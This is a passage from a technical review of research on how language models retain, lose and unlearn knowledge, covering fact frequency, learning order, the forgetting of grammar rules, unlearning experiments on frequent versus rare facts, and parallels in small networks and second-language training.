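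The share of the gain that the model kept fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps since it last saw the fact. It therefore lost as much between 100 and 200 steps after that encounter as between 1,000 and 2,000. Gains accumulate only if the model sees the fact again before the last gain has disappeared, so if the fact appears too rarely, more training of the same kind will never teach it. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval that still allows learning the learnability threshold. On this account, repetition protects a fact mainly by renewing the model's memory of it before that memory fades.

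Repeating exact copies of a passage produced larger immediate gains than repeating it in paraphrase, but the model forgot the exact copies faster, and after 2,000 steps the two had reached a similar level. In natural text, a fact that appears in 10,000 documents usually appears in thousands of different wordings, so counting documents cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of varied wording.

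In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into a pretraining corpus, randomly choosing how many times each text appeared, from zero to 256. The same number of copies left a weaker memory in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, so the strength of the memory depended on a text's share of the corpus. A model with 8 billion weights was better at supplying personal details from a name alone when the inserted biographies varied in wording, at least at high numbers of repetitions.

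The timing of the insertions also affected memorization. A model trained on the texts only in the first quarter of pretraining had not memorized them by the end, while a model trained on them only in the last quarter had memorized more than one trained on them throughout.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, found that models learn more frequent tokens earlier and are less likely to forget them. But common words also keep appearing throughout ordinary pretraining, so someone who looked only at the finished model might think it retained those words because it learned them early, when continued exposure had preserved them.

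### A rule that a small model learned and lost

"Grokking" is when a network learns to handle new examples long after it has fit its training examples. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) traces a similar delay in how small language models learn grammar. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, describe the opposite, where a model learns a rule that works on new examples and then stops following it, although the training data hasn't changed.

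The model has 11.5 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and was trained on web text for 4,400 steps. The rule being tested is that "she" follows a girl's name. Given "Sue cried because", the model passes if it gives "she" a higher probability than "he". Because "he" is more common in the web text overall, a model that doesn't use the name will fail. In the control sentence, "Tom cried because", the name and the overall frequency both make "he" more likely.

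By step 925, the model scored 0.94 on sentences it had not trained on. By about step 3,500, it scored close to zero, though it still passed the controls. The evidence for the rule was still in the data, and the drop was not visible in the overall loss. Scores rose and fell in the same way in two more runs with different random starting weights. The test included only 12 sentences of the "Sue" kind.

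The same kind of model kept the rule in all nine runs on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, and in none of nine runs on web text. Changing the amount of training data affected how far the score fell on web text but never reversed the outcome. Li and Sreedhar attribute the difference to support frequency, or how often the rule wins in the training text. For this rule, they counted each "she" within 16 tokens of a feminine word or name, which occurred about once every 600 tokens in TinyStories. They could not get a reliable figure for web text because their counter recognised only single-token names.

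They also tracked a contrast margin, which they averaged over many prompts with feminine names:

margin = log P("she") − log P("he")

The margin is positive when the rule is stronger than the general preference for "he", and negative when the preference is stronger. The TinyStories runs with the most data ended with an average margin of +3.68, which makes "she" about 40 times as likely as "he". The matching web runs ended at −0.52, which makes "he" about 1.7 times as likely as "she". In the two web runs where the margin was usable, it crossed zero at steps 2,800 and 2,900, and the test scores began to collapse at steps 2,800 and 3,000. Some of this agreement is expected, because the score and the margin both compare the same two probabilities.

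Li and Sreedhar conclude that the preference for "he" displaced the rule, and that the model did not lose the whole construction. The controls support this, because the model could still complete the sentences where the name and the preference agreed. How much of the rule remained inside the network is less clear. At the end of training on web text, a simple classifier that read the network's activity where it predicts the pronoun could identify the gender of the name 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On TinyStories the figure was 96 percent. But on web text the classifier had never done better than 64 percent, even while the model was following the rule. No one measured whether the model could relearn the rule faster than it first learned it, so the rule may have been either suppressed or removed.

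The model had mastered the rule about a fifth of the way through training but later lost it. Early learning is not permanent if a more frequent competing pattern keeps appearing in the training data. This counts against a simple version of premise 1, in which learning something early is enough to give it a privileged place. The result doesn't show that order has no effect, because both patterns were in the data from the start.

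### Destroying a rule and trying to restore it

TinyStories and web text differ in many ways besides how often "she" follows a girl's name. To isolate the evidence for a rule, Li and Sreedhar edited a single corpus and trained new models on each version. They did this most thoroughly for the rule that "an" comes before a vowel. TinyStories has 485,862 cases of "an" before a word that begins with a vowel and 20,731 cases of "a", a ratio of 23.4 to 1. They changed a random share *p* of these "an"s to "a". Each change removes an example for the rule and adds one against it, so the new ratio is

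(1 − *p*) × 485,862 ÷ (20,731 + *p* × 485,862)

Changing half of them leaves 242,931 examples for the rule and 263,662 against it, a ratio of 0.92.

| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Examples for the rule per example against | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 0.96 |
| 50 percent | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 66.7 percent | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 75 percent | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 90 percent | 0.11 | 0.13 |
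| All | 0 | 0.00 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the models in the last rows had learned to use "a" before vowels. Their scores on three unrelated kinds of grammar stayed within 0.05 of the original level. Li and Sreedhar had expected the rule to survive when the evidence for and against it was about even, but none of the three models at that level kept it reliably.

A similar test of the pronoun rule changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in TinyStories. Changing every case destroyed the rule in all three runs. Changing 44 percent of cases, which left the evidence about evenly split, did not fully destroy the rule in any run, but it clearly survived in only one.

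These edits add counter-evidence rather than remove evidence, which makes them closer to pre-emption in children. In earlier experiments, other researchers removed all direct examples of certain constructions from the training data, and models still learned some of them, apparently from related sentences.

In the opposite experiment, Li and Sreedhar tried to restore the pronoun rule by adding sentences to the web corpus in which "she" followed girls' names and "he" followed boys' names. They again trained new models from scratch. When the added sentences were as dense as they are in TinyStories, "she" was the first pronoun after the added girls' names 3,565 times as often as "he". The equivalent ratio in TinyStories, where the rule survives, is 7.9. Yet no model recovered the rule, even with three times as many added sentences. One run scored 0.92, but it failed the controls because it had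 begun to favour "she" in general. The average margin never rose above +0.16.

Changing when the sentences were added didn't help the model keep the rule either. When they all came in the first 2,400 steps, one run reached a perfect score during that period, then fell to 0.66 afterward. Adding them only after the usual point of collapse also failed in all three runs.

Li and Sreedhar describe this as an asymmetry in which a rule is easy to destroy but hard to restore. But the two experiments also differed in the names they used. The destructive edit changed the pronouns after the same names that appeared in the test, while the added sentences used other names so that a model could not pass by memorizing them. To recover, the model had to apply the rule from the added names to names like Sue, while the rest of the web text continued as before. It could learn every added sentence and still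 write "he" after "Sue". A fairer comparison would use the same names in both directions, or new names in both.

Most of the restoration runs also included the added sentences from the start, so they tested whether more evidence could prevent the loss. Only the runs that added sentences late tested whether it could reverse the loss. The failures are therefore weak evidence that a developer could not restore a lost rule by training directly on it.

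### Larger models and stronger competitors

The same rise and fall appears in models that other groups trained. Li and Sreedhar tested training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. The pronoun rule emerged early at every size from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. It then collapsed in the smaller models, most severely in the smallest, but not in those with 410 million weights or more. No one has tried editing the evidence at these larger sizes.

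Li and Sreedhar wrote down their predictions in advance, and 22 came true while 12 failed. The failures included their theory of how much support a rule needs to survive. Low support relative to a competitor is a warning sign, but nobody can yet say at what level a rule will be lost.

Some errors caused by competition between facts increase with model size. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) studies one such error, in which a common fact crowds out a rarer one, as when a model credits a famous scientist with an obscure colleague's work. These errors also increase linearly with the logarithm of relative popularity, which *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) defines as the number of examples of the common fact divided by the number for the rare one. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* attributes the effect of size to larger models being quicker to extend the common association to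 the rare case.

The two findings may be compatible. The pronoun rule is a generalization that covers thousands of names, so a larger model's greater ability to generalize could help preserve it. A rare fact is an exception to a common pattern, so the same ability could make it harder to retain. If so, larger models would retain broad patterns better than isolated exceptions, regardless of which developers wanted to keep.

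In the Competition Model, the girl's name and the general preference for "he" are two cues to the next pronoun. In the unedited web text, the first pronoun after one set of girls' names was "she" about 1.7 times as often as "he", so the name was right in roughly 63 percent of the cases where the two cues conflicted. An experienced speaker should learn to follow the name. The small model followed the name at first, then switched to the general preference for "he", which was the more common cue but the less reliable one if the names in its test had a similar ratio of pronouns. The larger Pythia models continued to follow the name, as people do, which suggests that the small model's switch had as much to do with its size as with its training data.

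## Whether frequent knowledge is harder to unlearn

A model recalls a fact better after seeing it many times, but that doesn't make the fact hard to change. Premise 2 needs evidence about change, and unlearning experiments provide some. Researchers train a model to stop producing a set of common and rare facts, then compare how much of each group survives. More of the common facts usually survive, but the size of the difference depends on how the researchers test for them, and in one experiment a round of fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) reversed the result.

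### How a forget loss acts on a confident model

In the unlearning objective (forget loss plus α times retain loss), Krishnan and colleagues set α between 5 and 25, which gives the retain loss much the larger weight. They applied the forget loss only to the words of the answer. They also kept training the model in the ordinary way on the wording of the questions, which made the process more stable. They compared three forget losses, where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

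| Method | Forget loss |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log P |
| SimNPO | −(2/β) × log σ(−(β/length) × log P − γ) |
| Refusal training | −log (probability of "I don't know") |

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary loss, and refusal training leaves out the correct answer. SimNPO is a form of preference training that uses only the worse answer of the usual pair. In its formula, β and γ are constants and the length is the number of tokens in the answer.

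To see how these losses treat a fact the model is sure of, start with how it computes probabilities. It gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If z is the correct token's logit and S is the sum of e^(logit) over all tokens, then

p = e^z / S, so log p = z − log S

If z rises by a tiny amount, the first term rises by the same amount, and log S rises by p times that amount, because the correct token makes up a share p of the sum. The slope of log p with respect to z is therefore 1 − p. Raising any other token's logit only increases S, so the slope of log p with respect to that logit is minus that token's probability.

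Gradient ascent lowers the correct token's logit at a rate proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. The rate is therefore 40 times as high at p = 0.6 as at p = 0.99. In a toy model with two possible answers, where training adjusts the logits directly, lowering the correct answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.6 takes about 16 times as many small steps as lowering it from 0.6 to 0.01. If a model is surer of frequent facts, this could be one reason they would be slow to unlearn.

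Gradient ascent pushes weakly on answers the model is confident in and hardest on answers it has already unlearned. If nothing limits this push, the model's general ability quickly drops to zero, as *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes. SimNPO multiplies the slope by a factor that shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely. With the constants Krishnan and colleagues used for their small models, the factor has shrunk by less than a quarter when the typical probability per token reaches one in a hundred. The slope still contains 1 − p, so SimNPO should also start slowly on confident answers.

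Other losses avoid the slow start. *CE-U* (Yang, 2025) trains the model towards a copy of its own predictions with the correct token's probability set to zero, which makes the push away from that token proportional to its predicted probability p. *CALIBURN* (2026) gives more weight to tokens that the model still predicts confidently. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) proves that, in models that fill in masked text, the gradient of a common measure of distance from a harmless target approaches zero when the model is nearly certain, and that swapping the measure's two arguments prevents this.

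Refusal training also avoids the problem of weak slopes. It raises the probability of the first word of "I don't know" and pushes every other token down in proportion to that token's probability, so a correct answer at 0.99 gets a harder push than one at 0.6. If weak slopes were the main reason that frequent facts resist unlearning, refusal training should remove most of the difference between frequent and rare facts. The slope also matters less than the formula implies, because Adam, the usual optimizer, enlarges the steps for weights whose slopes have been small.

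### Ten times as many biographies

Krishnan and colleagues controlled frequency by inventing the facts. They generated 10,000 people, each with a random birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained four GPT-2 models from scratch, with 20 million to 210 million weights. Biographies of about a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others. The training data also included questions and answers about half of the people, which taught the models to answer questions. For the frequent group and an equally large rare group, the models saw only biographies. After training, the models answered about 80 percent of questions correctly for both groups, so unlearning started from nearly the same accuracy for each.

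Krishnan and colleagues used only questions for the unlearning, such as which company a person worked for. They then tested whether the model could still answer the questions and whether it could fill in the employer when given the start of a biography.

In the smallest model, gradient ascent lowered question-answering scores to below 20 percent for both groups, at a similar rate. Biography completion scores ended about 20 points higher for the frequent group. The pattern was the same with SimNPO and in the larger models.

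The slope explanation fits these results poorly. It predicts that the model should lose answers about frequent people more slowly under the training that targets those answers, and it didn't. Frequency made a difference only in biographies, a format not used in the unlearning. Forgetting spread from questions to biographies more fully for rare people, and the model could still name many frequent people's employers in biographies but not in answers to questions.

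Training made 100 passes over the data, so even a "rare" biography appeared at least 100 times. The experiment therefore compares common facts with very common ones, and can't show what happens to a fact that appeared only once or twice in training.

Larger models showed a wider gap between the questions they could no longer answer and the biographies they could still complete, which made the suppression more misleading. Unlearning also impaired performance on people in neither the forget set nor the retain set. In the smallest model, question answering about them fell by 25 percent and biography completion by 10 percent.

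Refusal training was the exception to the frequency effect in these small models, because it made them forget almost nothing. They learned to reply "I don't know", but biography completion never fell below 98 percent for either group. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models simply memorized the phrase, which was new to them.

### Capitals, authors and trivia

For real facts, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights whose pretraining text they could search. They counted how often the two terms in each fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other.

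| Type of fact | Median count, rare group | Median count, frequent group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |
| Wikipedia trivia | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |

"Rare" is again relative. Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad, are in the rare group even though they appear together 44,341 times, compared with 28 million times for China and Beijing.

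They unlearned up to 100 facts from one group at a time and used facts of middling frequency as the retain set. They tested the model with reworded questions and with a true-or-false test, which showed it a question with its answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". For the same loss of general ability, scores on the reworded questions fell less for frequent facts than for rare ones. Even when scores for frequent facts did fall, their true-or-false scores stayed at 99 percent or above. Rare facts ended lower on both tests, although the descriptions of individual runs support a weaker claim for book authors, the set with the smallest ratio.

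A greater tendency to answer "True" can't explain the difference between the frequent and rare facts. It would let a model do well on such a test without any knowledge of the facts, but it should have helped equally with both kinds.

The OLMo experiments also test the slope explanation, which the small-model experiments couldn't do. Under refusal training, rare capitals and rare trivia were again easier to unlearn than frequent ones, even though this loss's slope is steepest for confident answers. Weak slopes may slow gradient ascent, but they can't be the only reason frequent facts are harder to unlearn.

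Comparing real facts isolates the effect of frequency less well than comparing invented biographies, because frequent and rare facts also differ in other ways. Some of the frequent trivia answers are common nouns such as "beer" and "news", while the rare ones include names such as "Namco" and "ESPN". *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) found that, in Mistral-7B, gradient ascent raised the loss on proper nouns by more than twice as much as on common nouns. This could account for part of the difference in trivia, but not for the difference in capitals, which are all proper nouns.

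While Krishnan and colleagues were searching for workable unlearning settings, the model collapsed more often than it forgot the targeted knowledge.

### When unlearning seemed to improve the answers

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues partly repeated the comparison in *Anatomy of Unlearning* (2026) and got a stranger result. They built DUET, a set of 28,600 questions and answers about Wikidata facts, and scored each fact's popularity by the number of Wikipedia links for the two things it connects. They then made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn either 482 popular or 482 rare facts about cities.

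They did this with two versions of the model. One was the released pretrained model. They fine-tuned the other on every question in DUET, so that it had recently seen popular and rare facts in the same question-and-answer form. The main score, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the reference answer's word sequence the model reproduces. Gradient ascent gave these results:

| Model and facts unlearned | Forget set, before | Forget set, after | Retain set, before | Retain set, after |
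|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, rare | 0.691 | 0.476 | 0.871 | 0.717 |
| Pretrained, popular | 0.766 | 0.918 | 0.871 | 0.864 |
| Fine-tuned, rare | 0.987 | 0.350 | 0.990 | 0.931 |
| Fine-tuned, popular | 0.935 | 0.206 | 0.990 | 0.733 |

In the pretrained model, training against popular facts appeared to improve recall of them. The same happened with two other methods, gradient difference, which adds a retain loss to gradient ascent, and NPO, which penalizes answers according to their probability in a frozen copy of the model. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the unlearning signal acts as extra training on familiar knowledge.

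*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, in the simple case of a single label, a gradient ascent step is guaranteed to lower the model's confidence in the label it penalizes. Training on many facts at once is more complicated, but a rise of 0.15 across hundreds of them needs another explanation.

Answer format is the most likely explanation for the rise in the ROUGE-L score on popular facts after unlearning. Borisiuk and colleagues also had a DeepSeek model judge whether the answers were factually correct, and by that measure accuracy on popular facts fell from 0.915 to 0.804. The pretrained model apparently knew most of the answers but phrased them differently from the references, perhaps in full sentences. After unlearning, its wording matched the references more closely, but it was wrong more often.

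A further clue is the rank of the correct answer's token among all the tokens the model could have produced. Before unlearning, the rank averaged 34 for popular facts and 9 for rare facts, even though the judge rated the answers about popular facts as more accurate. This would make sense if the model tended to start those answers with other words. Gradient ascent worsened the average rank only to 42 for popular facts, but to 230 for rare facts.

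The apparent improvement is therefore probably an artefact of the score, but judged accuracy still shows a frequency effect. In the pretrained model, it fell by 12 percent of its starting value for popular facts and by 37 percent for rare ones, from 0.584 to 0.368.

Fine-tuning reversed the order, and here the judge's scores and ROUGE-L give the same result. Unlearning lowered judged accuracy from 0.862 to 0.261 for popular facts and from 0.773 to 0.507 for rare ones. This is more evidence against the slope explanation, since the fine-tuned model reproduced nearly every answer before unlearning but lost far more than the pretrained model.

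In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to unlearn knowledge in models that read both images and text. Knowledge of invented faces and landmarks, which they had added by fine-tuning, fell sharply in the first pass, while knowledge of real ones from pretraining faded much more slowly. They point out that a developer can always restore the earlier weights to remove fine-tuned knowledge without harming other knowledge. No such weights exist for pretrained knowledge, and they prove that under certain assumptions forgetting it must damage other knowledge too. They did not vary frequency, and the real landmarks differed from the invented ones in how often, how early and alongside what other material they appeared in training.

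In the fine-tuned Llama model, though, gradient ascent did much more than undo the fine-tuning. Popular facts ended at 0.206, far below the 0.766 they had scored before any fine-tuning, and retained facts also ended below their pretrained level. Removing popular facts damaged retained facts more than removing rare ones did. The reason may be that popular facts share more of the model's weights with the rest of its knowledge, but nobody has tested that here.

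The reversal does not hold for every method or model. When Borisiuk and colleagues used UNDIAL, which trains the model on adjusted versions of its own predictions, the fine-tuned model's scores on popular facts fell only from 0.935 to 0.865, while its scores on rare facts fell from 0.987 to 0.648. In the pretrained version of another model, Gemma-7B, NPO lowered scores on popular facts from 0.698 to 0.429 and on rare facts only from 0.515 to 0.472. Borisiuk and colleagues find that rare facts are easier to erase from Gemma across the learning rates they tried, but at the rate used for these results, popular facts were easier to erase from the pretrained version. Qwen 2.5, a third model, behaved more like Llama.

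Their measure of popularity may add to the confusion. It sums the links for both halves of a fact, so "Cayenne is in France" scores 2,445, slightly higher than "Warsaw is the capital of Poland." France contributes most of the links, so the score can be high even if a corpus doesn't mention Cayenne often. "France" is also an easy guess for a model that has forgotten where Cayenne is.

### Repetition, wording and neighbouring facts

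Krishnan and colleagues used new phrasing each time they repeated a frequent biography, so the 20-point gap they found could come from repetition, varied phrasing, or both.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, varied the wording deliberately. They fine-tuned three models on invented facts about people, with one wording or three for each fact, and then unlearned some of the facts. Their score follows the trade-off between forgetting and retention as unlearning proceeds. At 0.5 the model loses retained facts as fast as targeted ones, and higher is better. These are the results for gradient ascent on facts about invented families:

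| How the training text presented the facts | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| One wording for every fact | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Three wordings for the forget set only | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Three wordings for the retain set only | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Three wordings for every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Facts mixed together in paragraphs | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Paragraphs with one fact per sentence | 0.61 | 0.57 |

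Presenting only the forget set in three wordings made unlearning harder in 19 of 20 comparisons across models, datasets and methods. But the models made the same number of passes over the data in each case, so three wordings also meant three times as much exposure to the forget set. The added difficulty could therefore come from repetition, variety or both.

The results show that frequent exposure alone isn't enough to make a fact hard to unlearn. When every fact had three wordings, the forget set had the same extra exposure, yet unlearning worked at least as well as with one wording in all 20 comparisons. Facts were harder to remove when the model had learned them better than the facts it was supposed to keep. This is partly because the score compares the losses on the two sets of facts. But a developer has to make the same comparison when deciding how far unlearning can go before the model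 becomes useless.

Entanglement with other facts had a larger effect than wording. When Wu and colleagues wove several facts about a person into a paragraph and tried to remove one or two, the family facts they wanted to keep disappeared about as fast as the targeted ones. Putting each fact in its own sentence restored most of the difference between them. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) found a similar effect in image models: every method did worse the more the forget set resembled the retain set.

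Krishnan and colleagues' invented biographies gave each fact its own sentence in both groups, so entanglement between facts is unlikely to explain the gap they found. It could explain part of the OLMo result, because text about Beijing connects it with thousands of other facts about China, while text about Oranjestad contains far fewer connections. The resistance to unlearning would then come from dependence between facts, or at least from shared context, and frequency would be correlated with it without causing it.

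The answer can also depend on the test. *ShadowBench* (2026) examined what models could still infer about people and other entities after unlearning. For popular entities, the model wrote the forbidden name in its reasoning more than 74 percent of the time and used it to connect one attribute with another. For obscure ones, it never produced the name but still answered 60 to 90 percent of the attribute questions correctly. Asking about attributes would therefore reveal surviving knowledge of both groups, but searching for the name would miss it for the obscure entities.

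Studies of memorization don't settle whether frequent knowledge is harder to unlearn, because a memorized example need not be a frequent one. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) measures memorization by how much more likely a model is to get an example right when that example is in its training data. Deleting one of a thousand copies of a fact makes almost no difference, so a very common fact can score close to zero. Unusual examples tend to score high, and the paper predicts that they are harder to unlearn. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) found the reverse on artificial data and small images: models that had memorized more unlearned the forget set faster.

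Chen and Amiri (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, score how hard each example is to unlearn based on the circuits (internal pathways) the model uses to process it. They use the scores to build easy and hard forget sets before any unlearning takes place. Comparing the scores with corpus counts would show whether the hard examples are also the common ones.

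The evidence so far moderately supports premise 2 on frequency, though all of it concerns facts rather than dispositions. After similar unlearning, frequent facts tend to be retrievable in more ways than rare ones, and entanglement is an unlikely cause of this difference in the invented biographies. There is weaker evidence that repetition itself makes a fact harder to remove when wording and context are held constant.

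Wei and colleagues already have models that could help separate the effect of repetition from that of wording. They tried three methods for unlearning half of the passages and biographies they had inserted 256 times into a pretraining corpus while keeping the other half. No method succeeded, and all three damaged the half the model was supposed to keep. Both halves had the same number of copies, so a difference in frequency can't explain the failure. Repeating the unlearning on texts inserted fewer times, both in these models and in the ones trained on paraphrases, would show how much repetition and wording each contribute to the difficulty of unlearning.

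## Whether what is learned first resists change

When pretraining documents arrive in random order, frequent facts also tend to appear early, so researchers can't tell from natural text whether appearing first has an effect of its own. To separate timing from frequency, they have to give a network equal exposure to different kinds of material and vary only the timing. Psychologists who study word learning tried this on small networks about 25 years ago, and others have since tried it on language models.

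### Early words in small networks

Adults name a picture faster if they learned the word for it early in childhood. Lambon Ralph and Ehsan (2006), in *Age of acquisition effects depend on the mapping between representations*, matched early and late words for frequency and found that students took 226 milliseconds longer to name pictures of the late ones. The difference was about a fifth of the average naming time.

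Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000), in *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, reproduced the age-of-acquisition effect in a network with 100 input units, 50 middle-layer units and 100 output units. Each item was a pattern of active and inactive inputs, and the network had to produce a slightly altered copy of it. They trained the network on one set of items, then added a second set while continuing to train on the first. At the end of training, the network still made larger errors on the late items. Even fairly small differences in when items were introduced left a lasting gap.

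Their explanation relies on the S-shaped unit, whose slope a(1 − a) almost vanishes as its activity a nears 0 or 1. For an output unit in such a network,

weight change = learning rate × error × a(1 − a) × activity of the incoming unit

If the right output is 0, a unit at 0.5 has an error of 0.5. Multiplying that by the sigmoid's slope at that point, 0.25, gives a correction of 0.125. A unit at 0.99 has almost twice the error, but the slope there is only 0.0099, so its correction is 0.0098, about 13 times smaller. Training on the early items pushes many units towards 0 or 1, so those that give the wrong output for late items are hard to correct.

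If flat slopes cause the effect, keeping the slope away from zero should remove it. One way is to add 0.1 to a(1 − a), which cuts the ratio in this example from 13 to 1.6. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, report that this eliminated the order effect in their network, but Ellis and Lambon Ralph still found one after a similar change. The two groups used different training sets, which may explain the conflict. When Mermillod and colleagues' network later learned new sets one after another, it forgot much less of its early material without the added constant than with it. This is the most direct sign from these small networks that what is learned first can resist change as well as end up better learned.

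The mechanism carries over poorly to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Their usual loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability the model gives the correct token, and its gradient with respect to that token's logit has size 1 − p. The gradient is therefore close to its maximum when p is 0.01, which makes the output easiest to correct when it is most wrong. Most units inside the network have no upper limit, although they are nearly flat for strongly negative inputs. Attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word, can still get stuck near 0 or 1, but the Adam optimizer partly compensates for this by rescaling its steps.

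Even in small networks, the order effect depends on the early items staying in training. Smith, Cottrell and Anderson point out in *The Early Word Catches the Weights* that later items overwrite earlier ones when training on the earlier ones stops. Continuing to train on the early items also gives them more total exposure. In Lambon Ralph and Ehsan's simulations, the second set was added after 750 of 5,000 passes, so the first set received about 18 percent more training. Mermillod and colleagues say that the original effect remained when total exposure was controlled for.

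Smith, Cottrell and Anderson also trained a network on 200 random patterns from the start and found that the patterns it learned sooner ended with lower errors (the correlation between learning time and final error was 0.75). This isn't good evidence that learning order affects final error, because an easy pattern would be learned early and end with a low error anyway. They found that the patterns learned first tended to be those most similar to the rest.

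Zevin and Seidenberg (2002), in *Age of Acquisition Effects in Word Reading and Other Tasks*, compared early and late words while keeping total exposure nearly equal. They trained a network to convert the spelling of 2,891 English words into sounds. Half of a set of 108 test words, the early words, appeared about ten times as often as the other half at the start of training, and the proportions reversed by the end. The two groups received 198 and 196 presentations per word in total. The network made fewer errors on the early words at first, but the two groups finished with identical average errors. However, the late words had been practiced more recently, which could have cancelled an advantage from early practice.

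Zevin and Seidenberg attribute the result to shared structure. A network that has learned to read "cat" and "dog" needs almost no training to read "cog", so learning "cog" late makes little difference. When they chose early and late words that overlapped very little in spelling or sound, the early words kept an advantage. Lambon Ralph and Ehsan tested four kinds of material and also found that the order effect was largest for arbitrary pairs and very small for items built from shared parts. Their students showed no advantage for early words when they read the words aloud instead of naming the pictures. Monaghan and Ellis later built a reading model whose vocabulary grew gradually, like a child's, and it did learn early words more robustly. Shared structure may therefore weaken the order effect without always removing it.

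If the same holds for a language model, training order should matter most for arbitrary facts, such as where a person was born, and least for grammar. But Hubble models trained on inserted biographies and book passages only in the first quarter of pretraining had not memorized them by the end. Small networks also overwrite early items that stop appearing in training, as these texts did.

### Blurred images at the start of training

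Another early experiment changed the quality of the first training data. A child with an untreated cataract can have poor vision for life, even after surgery. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) imitated the cataract by training image classifiers on blurred pictures and then switching to clear ones. Each picture was shrunk from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged again, which destroyed the fine detail. After the switch, every network trained on clear pictures for another 160 passes through the training data.

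If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes through the data, the damage was permanent, and the network made up to three times as many errors as normal. Forty passes of blurred images did the most harm when they began around pass 30 and little or none when they began much later. The affected networks saw as many clear images as the control network and had more training overall, so they didn't lack data. The effect also appeared with a constant learning rate, with Adam, and in a type of network designed to carry gradients easily to its lower layers, so units with near-zero gradients can't be the only cause.

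Achille and colleagues looked for the cause with Fisher information, which measures how much a network's predictions depend on a weight. For a single weight,

F = average of (slope of log probability for that weight)²

A weight's Fisher information, F, measures how much a small change in that weight alters the network's predictions, averaged over the training inputs and the network's own predicted answers. A weight with an F near zero can change with almost no effect on the predictions. Total Fisher information rose steeply early in training, then fell while accuracy continued to improve. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell in the same way. A network trained on blurred pictures relied mainly on its top layer, and if the blur ended too late, the balance between layers hardly changed afterwards.

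Networks first trained on upside-down pictures or scrambled labels soon recovered. Starting with random noise instead of pictures reduced final accuracy, but by less than blur did. Blur does more harm because the network learns that pictures contain no fine detail, and its later layers come to depend on that, whereas it learns nothing about pictures from noise.

Scrambled labels are the closest match to safety post-training, because both change which answer the network should give to the same input. The networks recovered quickly from scrambled labels, which suggests that answers learned early are easier to change than internal processing learned early. However, these were small image classifiers, and nobody scrambled only the labels for one harmful category.

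### Two languages, five schedules

Constantinescu and colleagues ran the most direct test of learning order in language models. They trained two models from scratch, GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa, which fills in hidden words. Both have around 130 million weights. The main experiments paired English with German, a related language, or Finnish, an unrelated one. Each language had 600 million tokens of film subtitles, books and Wikipedia, and the models usually made six passes over this text.

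| Schedule | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | One language | More text in the same language |
| Interleaved | L1 and L2 in alternating batches | None |
| Sequential | L1 only | L2 only |
| Sequential-interleaved | L1 only | L1 and L2 in alternating batches |
| Sequential with a penalty | L1 only | L2 only, with a penalty for changing important weights |

The interleaved and sequential schedules contain the same amount of each language, so comparing them isolates the effect of order. Constantinescu and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, whether they assigned higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, and how they performed on language-understanding tasks after a little further training. The researchers had the necessary tests only for English, so they made English the L2 in some runs and the L1 in others.

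Models trained on English from the beginning were slightly worse at it after six passes over the data than models trained on English after German or Finnish. With 48 passes over each language's data, the two groups performed about equally well. Starting the second language late therefore did no harm, whereas people who start late usually learn a second language less well.

Learning a language first gave it no lasting protection either. When English came first, the sequential models forgot it rapidly once training on English text stopped, and by the end their predictions showed almost no sign of it. They still lost much of their English when first-language training was extended to 48 passes, or about 29 billion tokens counting repeats. Models that kept training on English while learning the second language retained all of it. People who emigrate as adults don't normally need such continued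 exposure to retain their first language.

Similarity between the languages made little difference. In a smaller experiment, Constantinescu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models first on one of ten natural languages or the programming language Java, then on English. Models trained first on languages related to English predicted English text slightly better, but scores on English grammar showed no clear pattern. Training first on Java helped grammar more than training first on most of the natural languages did. Any interference from the first language may have occurred early in English training and disappeared as training continued.

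This result differs in part from earlier work. As Constantinescu and colleagues describe it, Miyu Oba and colleagues (2023) trained models on an L1 and then on L1 and L2 together. Those models also did better in L2 after training on L1 first, so a late start did no harm. But they did better still when the two languages were related, which implies that the first language had a more lasting influence. The second stage put both languages in the same context, which may have made L2 easier to learn. Constantinescu and colleagues do not explain the disagreement.

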